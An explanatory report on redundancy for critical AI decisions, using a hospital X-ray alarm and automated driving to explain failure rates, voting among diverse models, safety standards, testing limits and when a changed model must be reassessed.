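# Redundancy for critical AI decisions, and when a changed model must be assessed again

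## What a second system protects against, and what a model change undoes

Redundancy, in engineering, means having more than one way to reach or check a decision, so that one failure does not decide the outcome. Airliners carry several flight computers for this reason. AI developers apply the same idea to decisions too important to leave to one model by adding a second system, which may be a copy, a different model, a simple checker or a person. How well this protects against mistakes depends on whether the systems fail on different cases. It also depends on the systems staying as they were when somebody assessed them, and AI models rarely do, because developers retrain them, suppliers replace them and engineers rewrite the software around them. Whoever is responsible therefore has to choose a second system that catches the main model's mistakes, and notice when a change has put the old assessment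 out of date.

A hospital emergency department might use a program that reads every chest X-ray within a minute, looking for a collapsed lung (air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall). If the program raises an alarm, it calls a doctor to the patient at once. If it doesn't raise an alarm, the image waits in the ordinary queue for a radiologist, who may not reach it for hours.

### Fault, error and failure

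Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures because each marks a different place to intervene. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions, which form a chain. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, such as when the program stays silent over a patient who needed help.

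Suppose most of the collapsed lungs in the program's training images belonged to patients whom doctors had already treated, so a drainage tube is visible in the picture. The model trained on those images responds more to the tube than to the lung, which is the fault. The fault can lie dormant for months because the alarm keeps sounding for patients with tubes. Then someone comes in with a collapsed lung and no tube. The image activates the fault, and the model's score for "collapsed lung" is 0.1 when it should be near 1. This wrong score is the error. Because the score is below the alarm threshold, the program raises no alarm, which is the failure.

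The chain from fault to error to failure can break at any link. Avižienis and colleagues observe that many errors never reach the user. Whether one does depends partly on what they call protective redundancy, meaning parts that engineers add to keep an error from becoming a failure. If a second model scores the same image at 0.9, and either model's score can trigger the alarm, the original model is still wrong and its fault is still there, but the alarm brings a doctor to the patient. A component's failure is also a fault in the larger system that contains it, so the program's failure to sound the alarm is a fault in the emergency department. The department fails only if nobody else catches the collapsed lung in time. We therefore have to decide which system's failures to count before asking what a second system protects against.

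Documents define these terms differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international vocabulary standard in which an error may be a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. This nearly reverses the first two links in the 2004 order, so anyone comparing two safety documents should read their definitions first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) still uses the 2004 order, applying it to AI agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. There, a badly formed tool call is an error from which the agent may recover, while an unauthorized disclosure of data is a failure even if the final answer is right.

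### Missed alarms and false alarms

The X-ray program can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a collapsed lung, or it can raise a false alarm that leads to a call to a patient whose lungs are fine. Suppose the program reads 10,000 images a year, of which 100 show a collapsed lung. If it misses 5 of the 100 and raises a false alarm on 198 of the other 9,900, it is right on almost 98% of images. A program that never raised an alarm would be right on 99%, even though it would miss all 100 collapsed lungs. A single accuracy figure is therefore useless for this decision, and assessors have to count the two kinds of mistake separately.

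Missed and false alarms also differ in the harm they do. A missed alarm may lead to a death, while a false one may take up ten minutes of a doctor's time. That seems a reason to make the alarm sensitive, but frequent false alarms may make staff slower to respond, which does some of the same harm as missed alarms. In the figures above, 198 of 293 alarms are false, about two in three. The hospital can move the threshold to reduce one kind of error, but this increases the other. With a second system, the voting rule also affects the balance. If either model can sound the alarm, misses fall and false alarms rise, and if both must agree, the opposite happens.

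Staff on the ward can't tell a program that has crashed from one that has found nothing wrong, because both are silent. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones. If the program sent a short message for every image it read, a crash would become a signalled failure, and the messages would take almost no resources. Avižienis and colleagues add that the mechanisms that watch for failures can miss one or report one that never happened, so a checker brings its own missed and false alarms.

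### Four kinds of second system

The simplest addition is an identical copy, the same model running on a second computer. It protects against hardware and service faults such as a dead disk, a lost connection or a server restart. Hardware components tend to fail independently, so two machines seldom fail at the same time. A copy can also help with software faults that depend on load and timing and disappear on a second try. It doesn't help with the drainage-tube fault, because the same model repeats its error when it gets the same input, as Machida points out in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*. Giving the copy a different input helps somewhat, and a vehicle with two cameras at different angles can already do this. In the hospital, a second X-ray from the side might reveal a collapsed lung that the front view hides, but if the patient has no drainage tube, a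 model that relies on seeing one could still miss the collapse.

A diverse version is a system built for the same decision with different data, or a different architecture, developer or sensor. It can protect against design faults, which a copy reproduces exactly. The idea comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, so a mistake in the specification reaches every team. Shared training data can likewise give learned models the same fault. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) lists sources of diversity that range from entirely different kinds of model to the same network trained from a different starting point. These probably don't protect equally well. A second network that starts from different random numbers but trains on the same images will probably respond to tubes as well, while a model that another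 developer trained on untreated patients may not. If every version is wrong, no way of combining their outputs helps, as *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) notes for systems that find objects in camera images. Engineers call the failure of several systems from one cause a common-cause failure, and only measurement can show how exposed a given pair is to it.

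A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches the model in use and can block or replace its output. Without being able to read an X-ray, it can check that the image shows a chest, that the exposure lies within the range the developers tested, and that a score arrived within the minute. If a check fails, a fallback takes over, which here means that the image goes straight to the radiologist on duty. Monitors thus address unsuitable inputs, late or missing outputs, and outputs that break a rule someone can write down. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that engineers should treat the AI parts of a critical system as untrusted black boxes and guard them from outside in this way, because nobody knows exactly how those parts work. They also concede that perception is hard to check without more AI. A monitor with simple rules will not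 detect the collapsed lung that the model missed, and a monitor that could detect it would be another image model with its own faults.

The remaining safeguard is the person. Unlike the software, a radiologist has the patient's history, can ask a colleague, and can go and listen to the patient's chest. This makes people the natural defence against cases that nobody foresaw when they built the system. But people in these arrangements seldom judge independently. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, the technician accepts it, and a wrong action follows, although no single part appears to have failed. A radiologist who opens an image already knowing that the software raised no alarm is in much the same position.

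### Why learned models differ from ordinary programs

Much of this engineering was developed for hardware and hand-written programs. It is harder to apply to learned models, partly because they have no complete specification. A programmer works from a statement of what the software should do, and a tester can check the result against it. Developers train a model from examples instead, so the nearest thing to a specification of "collapsed lung" is a collection of images that radiologists have labelled, some of them wrongly. If the model does not flag a faint and disputable case, there may be no document that settles whether it failed. Avižienis and colleagues recognised that even a conventional service can meet its specification and still be unacceptable, and that calling something a failure can take judgment. With learned models, such judgment is ordinarily needed. The problem is worse for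 general-purpose models that do open-ended office work, where correctness is hard to state and check. Bloomfield and Rushby sum up the available standard as "I know it when I see it".

Learned models also err on some share of inputs when nothing is broken. A model that misses 5 collapsed lungs in 100 is still working as built when it misses one. The chain from fault to failure still applies, but the fault is in the training data or the learning algorithm, and there is usually no line of code to correct. Developers can retrain the model, but that also changes its behaviour on other images. Machida concludes that providers should assume wrong outputs will occur with low probability and design the system to limit their effect. A second system for a learned model therefore has to handle errors routinely, unlike a spare flight computer, which is needed only after a rare breakdown.

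Two models that each draw a box around the collapsed part of a lung will almost never draw the same box, and both may be right. Nagao and Machida describe the tolerance that object-detection systems use to compare such outputs. Two boxes count as the same detection if they carry the same label and overlap enough, where overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 10 square centimetres that share 8 cover 12 between them, so their overlap is 8/12, or about 0.67. Somebody has to decide whether 0.67 is enough, and that decision affects how often the models appear to agree. Yes-or-no alarms can be compared directly, but findings written in sentences also need a rule for what counts as agreement. Agreement can also mislead, since a model that responds to drainage tubes rather than to the collapse itself will agree with a sound one about every patient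 who has a tube.

### What a baseline assessment covers

A learned model's errors depend so heavily on its inputs that an error rate means little unless the conditions behind it are stated. Robustness is how well a system keeps working under errors, faults, unusual inputs and attacks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that machine learning researchers divide it into two kinds. Natural robustness concerns noise and ordinary change. For example, a hospital's new X-ray machine may produce slightly different images, which shift the model's outputs even though the model has not changed. Adversarial robustness concerns deliberate interference, such as altering an image in a way that a human viewer cannot see but that flips the result. Nolte and colleagues also point out that researchers mostly study models, whereas what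 is used in practice is a whole system. A system can be more or less robust than the model inside it. An alarm with a fragile model may still be fairly robust if a monitor diverts unfamiliar images, but a faulty image converter will make the alarm unreliable even if the model is robust.

A baseline assessment is the documented assessment of a particular version, against which people compare later changes. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions and evidence, and that the evidence must come from the exact configuration in service. If the hospital uses two models, a monitor and a radiologist, its baseline would have to record a good deal:

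- the version of each model and the score at which each sounds the alarm
- the image-processing software in front of them, and the monitor's limits
- the X-ray machines and the kinds of patient in the test
- who answers an alarm, and how fast
- missed and false alarms for each model separately and for the whole arrangement

None of this carries over automatically to the next version. With hand-written software, an engineer can often trace which functions a change touches and argue that the rest will behave as before. That argument doesn't work for a retrained model, because retraining adjusts numbers the model uses to read every image. The new model may do better on average and still miss patients the old one caught. Pan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to changes in prompts, tools, policies and workflows. They say someone should document each change and retest whatever it affects,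 since the earlier evidence may no longer be valid. They would treat a system that updates itself from experience the same way, counting every lasting self-update as a new version.

Changing a model removes the grounds for saying how good the system is, even though the change does not show that the system has become worse. Avižienis and colleagues give the original definition of dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted", so it depends on those grounds. Product law sets its own threshold for a new assessment, which the EU AI Act calls a substantial modification, but much smaller changes are enough to raise engineering doubts.

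### How a change to one part weakens the whole

Suppose an alarm from either of the hospital's two models is enough. At the baseline, out of 100 patients with collapsed lungs, model A misses 5 and model B misses 6, but together they miss only the 1 patient that both miss. Model A's developer then releases an update that misses only 3, a clear improvement in any test of model A alone. But the developer trained the update on images much like those used to train model B, and all 3 of the patients it misses are among model B's 6. The two models together now miss 3 patients instead of 1. The new model A would miss the same 3 by itself, so model B now adds only false alarms.

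A model update can also make other parts of the system less effective. For example, the monitor might send an image to the radiologist whenever model A's score falls between 0.4 and 0.6, as a sign of doubt. If the update pushes nearly all scores towards 0 or 1, the monitor will keep running but send almost no images. Radiologists who find the new version right more often may look less closely at the images it doesn't flag. Problems can also start outside the models. Pan and colleagues mention a delayed monitor and an overly broad permission among the things that can undermine an otherwise capable model, and a new X-ray machine would affect both of the hospital's models at once.

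Redundancy makes such losses hard to see. The output stays correct while one part covers for another, and Avižienis and colleagues warn that this masking can conceal a progressive and eventually fatal loss of protection. If model B had stopped raising alarms before the update, model A would still have caught 95 of every 100 collapsed lungs, and the ward would have missed four more cases over a year. A log of each model's separate output would have revealed the failure within a week or two, but a log of alarms alone might never have revealed it.

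## Setting the requirement: which decisions need a backup, and how reliable it must be

Before the hospital looks for a second model, somebody has to decide how many collapsed lungs the alarm may miss. Without that limit, nobody can judge whether one model is enough or whether the updated pair that missed 3 patients in 100 was still acceptable.

### From harm to a tolerable failure rate

Five steps lead to the number. For the X-ray alarm they might go like this:

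1. List what each wrong or missing decision would cause. A missed collapse may cost a life, a false alarm costs a doctor's time, and a crash delays every urgent image.
2. Note how quickly someone must act. Some collapsed lungs become life-threatening within minutes, so a radiologist who reads the image next morning is no backup. The same radiologist would do perfectly well for a program that looks for slow-growing nodules.
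3. Ask whether a safe state exists, meaning a condition in which the system can stop deciding without causing harm. The alarm has one only while a radiologist is free to read new images at once.
4. Set a tolerable failure rate for each kind of mistake. The hospital might accept one missed collapse a year, or 1 in 100 of those it sees.
5. Divide that rate among the parts. If two models missed patients independently, each could miss 1 in 10, because 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100.

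The last step is the least reliable. At the baseline, one of the hospital's two models missed 5 patients in 100 and the other missed 6. If those misses had been unrelated, both models would have missed the same patient about 0.3 times in 100, but they did so once in 100.

The rate also needs a suitable unit. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends failures per demand for a system that acts only in an emergency, such as a reactor's shutdown system, and failures per hour for one that controls a dangerous process all the time. It suggests failures per flight for flight control, because the risk is highest at take-off and landing. The X-ray alarm resembles the shutdown system, and each patient with a collapsed lung is a demand.

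Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, work through the steps for a BMW system that drives the car itself in motorway traffic jams. Overall, the system must cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do, by some safety margin. They then list hazards for the whole car without asking about causes, since a bug, a broken chip and a neural network's misjudgment can all produce the same crash. For each hazard, the team can accept the risk, change the product or set a requirement. In their examples, which use numbers chosen for clarity over realism, a tree falling just in front of the car is rare enough to accept. Automatic lane changing would need a failure rate that the planned sensors could not plausibly reach, so they leave the function out, and removing a decision from the system in this way may well cost less than backing it up.

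Suppose a car encounters a vehicle stopped partly in its lane every 50 hours, always hits it if the system doesn't react, and kills someone in 1 of 10 such crashes. If the system never reacted, there would be 2 fatal crashes per 1,000 hours. The team allows this hazard to cause one fatal crash per billion hours. Dividing the allowed rate by the rate with no reaction gives 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the system may fail in at most 1 of 2 million encounters. Werling and colleagues take a number that small as a sign that the design needs redundancy.

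### Systems that may stop and systems that must keep working

A lane-keeping assistant that detects a fault can switch itself off and leave the steering to the driver, who already has both hands on the wheel. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, points out that the first edition of the car industry's safety standard tacitly assumed that all functions could safely switch off like this. An airliner's flight control, by contrast, cannot safely stop while the aircraft is in the air.

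BMW's traffic-jam system lies in between. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car brakes to a controlled stop in its lane, which is tolerable at traffic-jam speeds. But the car must still steer, sense its surroundings and brake until it has stopped, so part of the system has to keep working after a fault.

How much redundancy a system needs depends partly on whether it can stop safely. If it can, two channels that halt the system whenever they disagree may be enough. If it can't, the designers need a third opinion or a trusted fallback, because a disagreement between two channels doesn't show which is wrong. Stopping also causes delays. If an alarm sends every doubtful image to the radiologist, a queue soon builds up.

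### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets no maximum failure rate. Article 15(4), given in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. The article lists redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, only as one way a provider "may" make a system robust, so a provider can comply by reaching the required resilience another way. *Recital 75* gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when something anomalous happens or the system leaves its intended limits. Such a mechanism helps only where a safe state exists, and recitals explain the law but are not binding by themselves. The Act does require a second decision-maker for certain biometric identifications, which two people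 must verify under Article 14(5).

Taken literally, "as resilient as possible" would have no upper limit. Nolte and colleagues read it together with the "appropriate level" of robustness in Article 15(1) and the risk-management rules in Article 9, which allow some residual risk. On their reading, the provider must weigh the system's purpose and the state of the art, and regularly review the level it has chosen. The provider therefore has to justify a number, and the five steps above are one way to do that.

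These duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone high-risk systems in Annex III, such as those used in hiring or education
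- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that Annex I covers

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards the Commission had requested for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that systems already on the market before these dates have a grace period, whose scope the amendment clarified. A significant change to a system's design ends the grace period.

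### How safety standards divide a target between channels

Functional-safety standards cover electrical and electronic systems whose malfunction could injure people. The general one, IEC 61508, sorts tolerable failure rates into four safety integrity levels (SILs), which Werling and colleagues reproduce:

| Level | Failures per demand | Failures per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
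| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A higher level requires developers to use more rigorous methods, but using those methods doesn't show that the software achieves the rate in the table. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still could not agree on what following a level's practices proves.

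Cars have their own standard, ISO 26262, with levels from ASIL A to ASIL D. Schildbach explains that engineers score how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how hard it is for a driver to control, then add the scores. The highest possible total, 10, gives ASIL D. BMW's half-blocked lane scores 3 for severity, 2 for exposure and 3 for controllability, for a total of 8, which gives ASIL B. The standard recommends redundancy mainly at the highest level. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) notes that the standard's software part highly recommends independent parallel redundancy for ASIL D but not for ASIL C.

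Both standards let channels share a target. IEC 61508 allows two sufficiently independent elements to count together as one level higher than either alone. The equivalent in ISO 26262 is decomposition, which lets engineers replace, for example, one ASIL D requirement with two ASIL B requirements on separate channels. The channels can have different targets. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a nuclear protection system whose software-based primary part had a target of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, while its hardwired secondary part, which used no software, had a stricter target.

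To claim the lower levels, engineers have to show that the channels won't fail together. They have to address interference, where a fault in one program spreads to another on the same computer. Schildbach lists the usual protections as separate memory, a watchdog that enforces each program's running time, and checks on messages between computers. Engineers also have to address common causes. *Organization of machine learning based product development* (2019) gives the example of two neural networks that read the same camera, so that one corrupted sensor defeats both. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes that redundant learned components should each have a different model, different training data and a different development team. These precautions make shared failures less likely, but evidence that engineers took them doesn't measure how often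 shared failures happen.

Even if only a few of the sensors' misses share a cause, the system can fall far short of its target. BMW's design uses a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner), and brakes if at least two of the three detect the obstacle. If their misses were independent, each could miss 1 encounter in 2,500 and the system would still meet the target of 5 × 10⁻⁷, because the probability of two missing the same obstacle would be about 3 × (1/2,500)². But if 1 in 100 of the camera's misses had a cause that made the radar miss the obstacle too, those cases alone would occur in 4 of every million encounters, which is eight times the target.

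Decomposition also fits learned models badly. ISO 26262 allows the lower level only if each channel can meet the original requirement alone, and Werling and colleagues concede that none of theirs can, since every sensor channel sometimes misses things. They therefore developed all three to the full ASIL B, even though the voting protects against faults in any one of them. Newer documents on AI have not solved this problem. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the car standards to AI, and *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that it covers the AI system while ISO 26262 still covers the rest of the vehicle. But Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the whole-vehicle target into an error rate for the AI component, which is the hard part. The cross-industry technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses both AI inside safety functions and conventional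 safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. It sets no requirements, which ISO and IEC have left to another document, TS 22440.

### What a clean test shows

If a model fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 10,000 and n at 30,000, that chance is just under 5%, and it is even lower if p is higher. A run of 30,000 cases without a failure therefore supports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. No failures in n cases gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, and a single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

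Only relevant cases count towards n. To show that it misses fewer than 1 collapsed lung in 100, the hospital's alarm must catch 300 out of 300, which would take three years because the hospital sees 100 a year. The thousands of healthy chests the alarm reads in that time don't count, because they can't reveal a miss. For BMW's half-blocked lane, Werling and colleagues say about 2 million clean trials are needed, which is enough for an average estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. A 95% bound at that level would take 6 million. Dividing the target is attractive partly because a sensor that may miss 1 in 2,500 needs only about 7,500 clean trials.

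The rule also assumes that the cases represent real use, that the version stays the same, that somebody judges every result correctly, and that the cases are independent. Thirty thousand video frames from one afternoon's drive amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent cases. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when assessors doubt independence and start with too little confidence in the system, a growing failure-free record eventually lowers their confidence. This happens because tests that keep repeating each other would also produce a very long failure-free record.

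### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Civil aviation has long used a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini show that this is less strict than it looks. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met the limit would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But it is hard to demonstrate that a system meets the limit. They calculate that an observer with no prior knowledge who sees a program run for some period without failure should give it only a 50% chance of running that long again. Establishing a 50% chance of surviving a billion hours would therefore require observing a billion hours without failure.

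Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testing would take. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, a single test unit would run for over a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 units, the average wait would still be 114 years.

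Both papers reject multiplying two programs' failure rates to estimate how often both will fail, because this assumes the failures are independent. Under that assumption, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 cases would together fail once in a million. But checking independence at such low rates would take as much testing as showing that a single program fails only once in a million cases. By the 3/n rule, that means 3 million cases without a failure.

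Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run fast. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, a little over a year of testing would be enough. Many AI decisions are slow in this sense. A computer could score 30,000 X-rays in under an hour, but the hospital would first have to find 30,000 patients with a confirmed collapsed lung. It would also need nearly perfect labels, since radiologists who mislabel 1 image in 1,000 can't verify an error rate of 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point in 2011, when cheap simulation had made far longer tests possible but left it uncertain whether the simulator was right and its results were judged correctly. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, as others had supposed, because that depends on the system and the budget.

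### Prior evidence and operating data

The main reply is that assessors rarely start from ignorance. They may know that a simple, well-verified safety channel backs up the learned model, and Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with test results. But a full mathematical description of prior belief may bring in assumptions nobody can defend. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the method finds the least favourable description consistent with them.

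*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) compares this with the calculation in *Driving to Safety*, by the RAND Corporation researchers Kalra and Paddock (2016). American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so under the 3/n rule a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles without a death before anyone can claim that it is as safe. If assessors are already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than that, the method assigns their remaining 10% of doubt to a death rate just above that of human drivers, which takes the most miles to rule out. Their odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, so the evidence needs only to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles without a death. Assessors who start with just 10% confidence have odds of 1 to 9 and need 476 million miles,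 more than the 3/n rule requires.

One failure greatly increases the mileage this method requires. To support a stricter limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles with the same 90% confidence, Zhao and colleagues require 3.88 billion miles if one death occurs, about twenty times what their formula gives if there are none.

A new version also weakens the evidence. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the assessors are certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80% confident, about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed, because the assessors' strong initial confidence was in the old version, and they can judge the new one only by comparison with it.

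The conclusion then depends on where the prior confidence comes from. Littlewood and Strigini warned that anyone claiming a million hours after testing for a thousand must have more or less believed the million before testing. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that costly analyses claiming very improbable accidents are often wrong, which is a reason to require separate evidence for the 90% figure.

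Data from real use can replace some of that belief if the records are detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that logs which count failures without separating missed alarms from false ones can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Separating the two takes work, because when a safety monitor brakes the car and nothing happens, analysts have to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done to judge whether the braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad also describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to deploy vehicles in stages, so that few people are exposed while confidence is low and each safe period justifies the next expansion.

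For some systems the evidence will still fall short of the requirement. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini saw three honest options: keeping the system out of use, deploying it while admitting limited confidence, or setting a less strict requirement, at least for its early life. They considered relaxing the requirement a political decision about acceptable risk and thought nobody should present it as a technical finding.

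## Arranging parallel models: copies, different versions and voting

Suppose the hospital has set a limit of 1 missed collapse in 100, and its only model misses 5. Adding one or two models might bring the system within that limit, depending on when they run, how they differ, what input they receive and how the system combines their answers.

### Standby, copies and different versions

A standby model takes over when the main one stops. Until then, the spare computer can do other work, but the system has to detect that the main model has failed. A crash or a missed deadline is easy to detect, but if the model wrongly gives an image of a collapsed lung a score of 0.1, that looks like any other low score and the standby never starts. To catch wrong answers, the hospital has to run both models on every image.

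In what hardware engineers call lockstep, two units carry out the same operations in parallel, so a mismatch reveals a fault. With a third unit, a majority vote can also mask the fault, as long as only one unit fails at a time, as *A Roadmap Towards Resilient Internet of Things for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) explains.

Two identical networks that receive the same input should give the same output. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) does not test this arrangement because it would reveal only random hardware errors. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) recommends identical AI components that must reach a consensus, with a person reviewing disagreements, partly to guard against one component making an unethical decision. However, identical copies would agree on the bad decision, as with the drainage-tube fault.

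Copies may need some variety even to protect against hardware faults. If two copies share one graphics processor, a single fault can cause the same error in both. *A software-only approach to enable diverse redundancy on Intel GPUs* addresses this problem. The Boeing 777 goes much further. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (2026), its computing channels use different microprocessors and compilers, and its designers also duplicated the power supplies and data buses.

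### What each voting rule does to misses and false alarms

Let each model miss a share m of collapsed lungs and raise a false alarm on a share f of the other images. If the models err independently, the rates for the whole arrangement follow from multiplication:

- **Any one of two:** the system misses a patient only if both models do, so the miss rate is m². It avoids a false alarm only if both stay silent, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − f)².
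- **Both of two:** one silent model is enough to miss a patient, so the miss rate is 1 − (1 − m)². The false-alarm rate is f².
- **Two of three:** at least two models must err together, so the miss rate is 3m²(1 − m) + m³, and the false-alarm rate is 3f²(1 − f) + f³.

With m at 5% and f at 2%, the hospital's 10,000 images a year, 100 of them showing a collapsed lung, would give these results:

| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Misses a year | False alarms a year |
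|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 5% | 2% | 5 | 198 |
| Any one of two | 0.25% | 3.96% | 0.25 | 392 |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 0.04% | 9.75 | 4 |
| Two of three | 0.725% | about 0.12% | 0.7 | 12 |

"Any one of two" and "two of three" both meet the limit of 1 in 100. The hospital could avoid about 380 false alarms a year by buying a third model and using "two of three", but it would have nearly three times as many misses. All these figures assume that the models' errors are independent, which wasn't true of the hospital's own pair. The next section tests this assumption.

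Voting also increases errors on cases that the models usually get wrong. If each of three models misses 70% of collapsed lungs that have no drainage tube, a two-of-three vote would miss 78% of them, even if the models' errors are independent. Good average performance across all patients can hide such a group.

### N-version machine learning

In 2019 Machida adapted N-version programming to learned models, treating each model as a black box. The system can use different models, different inputs or both. In one of Machida's numerical examples, each model errs on 20% of cases, two models share half their errors, and a model that errs on one picture has a 40% chance of erring on another picture of the same scene. With two models and one picture, both answers are wrong in 10% of cases (0.2 × 0.5). The figure is 8% with one model and two pictures (0.2 × 0.4), and about 6% with two models that each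 get a different picture.

With the "any one" rule, such figures translate directly into fewer misses for an alarm. The rule doesn't work for a car that has to name one of 62 traffic signs, because one right answer out of two helps only if there is a way to tell which answer is right.

Machida, in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, also from 2019, therefore measured two things. Coverage of errors is the share of test cases that at least one version gets right, or 100% minus the joint failure rate. Certainty is the share that every version gets right. On 2,520 images of Belgian traffic signs, diversity raised coverage a little and lowered certainty a lot:

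| Versions | Coverage | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| One convolutional network | 94.84% | 94.84% |
| Three learning algorithms | 96.59% | 80.91% |
| Three network designs | 97.46% | 87.26% |
| One network, four variants of each image | 96.55% | 65.83% |

The four image variants were the original, a shifted copy, a rotated copy and a copy with added noise. Using them did not help the network read stop signs. It misread 3 of the 45 stop signs in every variant and read only 13 correctly in all four. A simpler network that made almost twice as many errors overall read all 45 correctly, so a model that performs worse on average can still be a useful check on a better one.

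Under majority voting, though, weaker models can outvote a better one. On 10,000 handwritten digits, Machida's best model made 109 errors and the other two made 293 and 296. If the models' errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 99.85% of the time. Using the actual overlaps, Machida calculated 98.07%, worse than the best model's 98.91% on its own. His counts imply that the vote corrected 20 of the best model's errors but lost 104 of its right answers because both other models were wrong. Before paying for a third model, a hospital can check on its own test images whether voting corrects more of the best model's errors than it adds.

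Nagao and Machida found the same trade-off with object detectors in a driving simulator. As they went from one detector to five, coverage rose from 80.6% to 95.6% and certainty fell from 80.6% to 62.8%. They argue that the reliability of any voting rule must lie between certainty and coverage. Pairs of detectors from the same family, YOLO, covered about 85%, and the best mixed pair covered 93%.

They advise choosing a third detector that is seldom right on the same objects as either of the first two. That raises coverage, but a poor detector would also meet this criterion. On a standard measure that penalises both missed and spurious objects, their trio with the highest coverage scored at most 0.557 across the voting rules they used, while one of its members scored 0.570 alone.

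### Comparing outputs that never match exactly

Hardware engineers usually compare redundant outputs bit for bit and treat any mismatch as an error. Two different models would fail that test on almost every image. For example, they might give scores of 0.91 and 0.88, which both mean "collapsed lung" but don't match exactly. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* proposes a semantic comparison, which checks whether the outputs have the same meaning and allows correct answers to vary. For the X-ray alarm, two scores agree if they lie on the same side of the threshold. For an object detector, two outputs agree if the labels match and the boxes overlap enough.

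The same method can give a single model several different inputs. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024) is a tool that does this in four steps:

1. Make two or three variants of the image, such as the original, its mirror image and a copy shifted by a few pixels.
2. Run the same detector on each.
3. Undo the change in each result, so that a box found in the mirror image moves back to its place in the original.
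4. Merge the results by voting, by averaging or by taking the maximum.

Leaving out the third step would make correct results look wrong. This probably explains part of the drop Nagao and Machida found when they combined up to five side-by-side cameras and scored the results against the centre camera's view. Even when they kept every camera's detections, the detection score fell from 0.522 with one camera to 0.387 with five.

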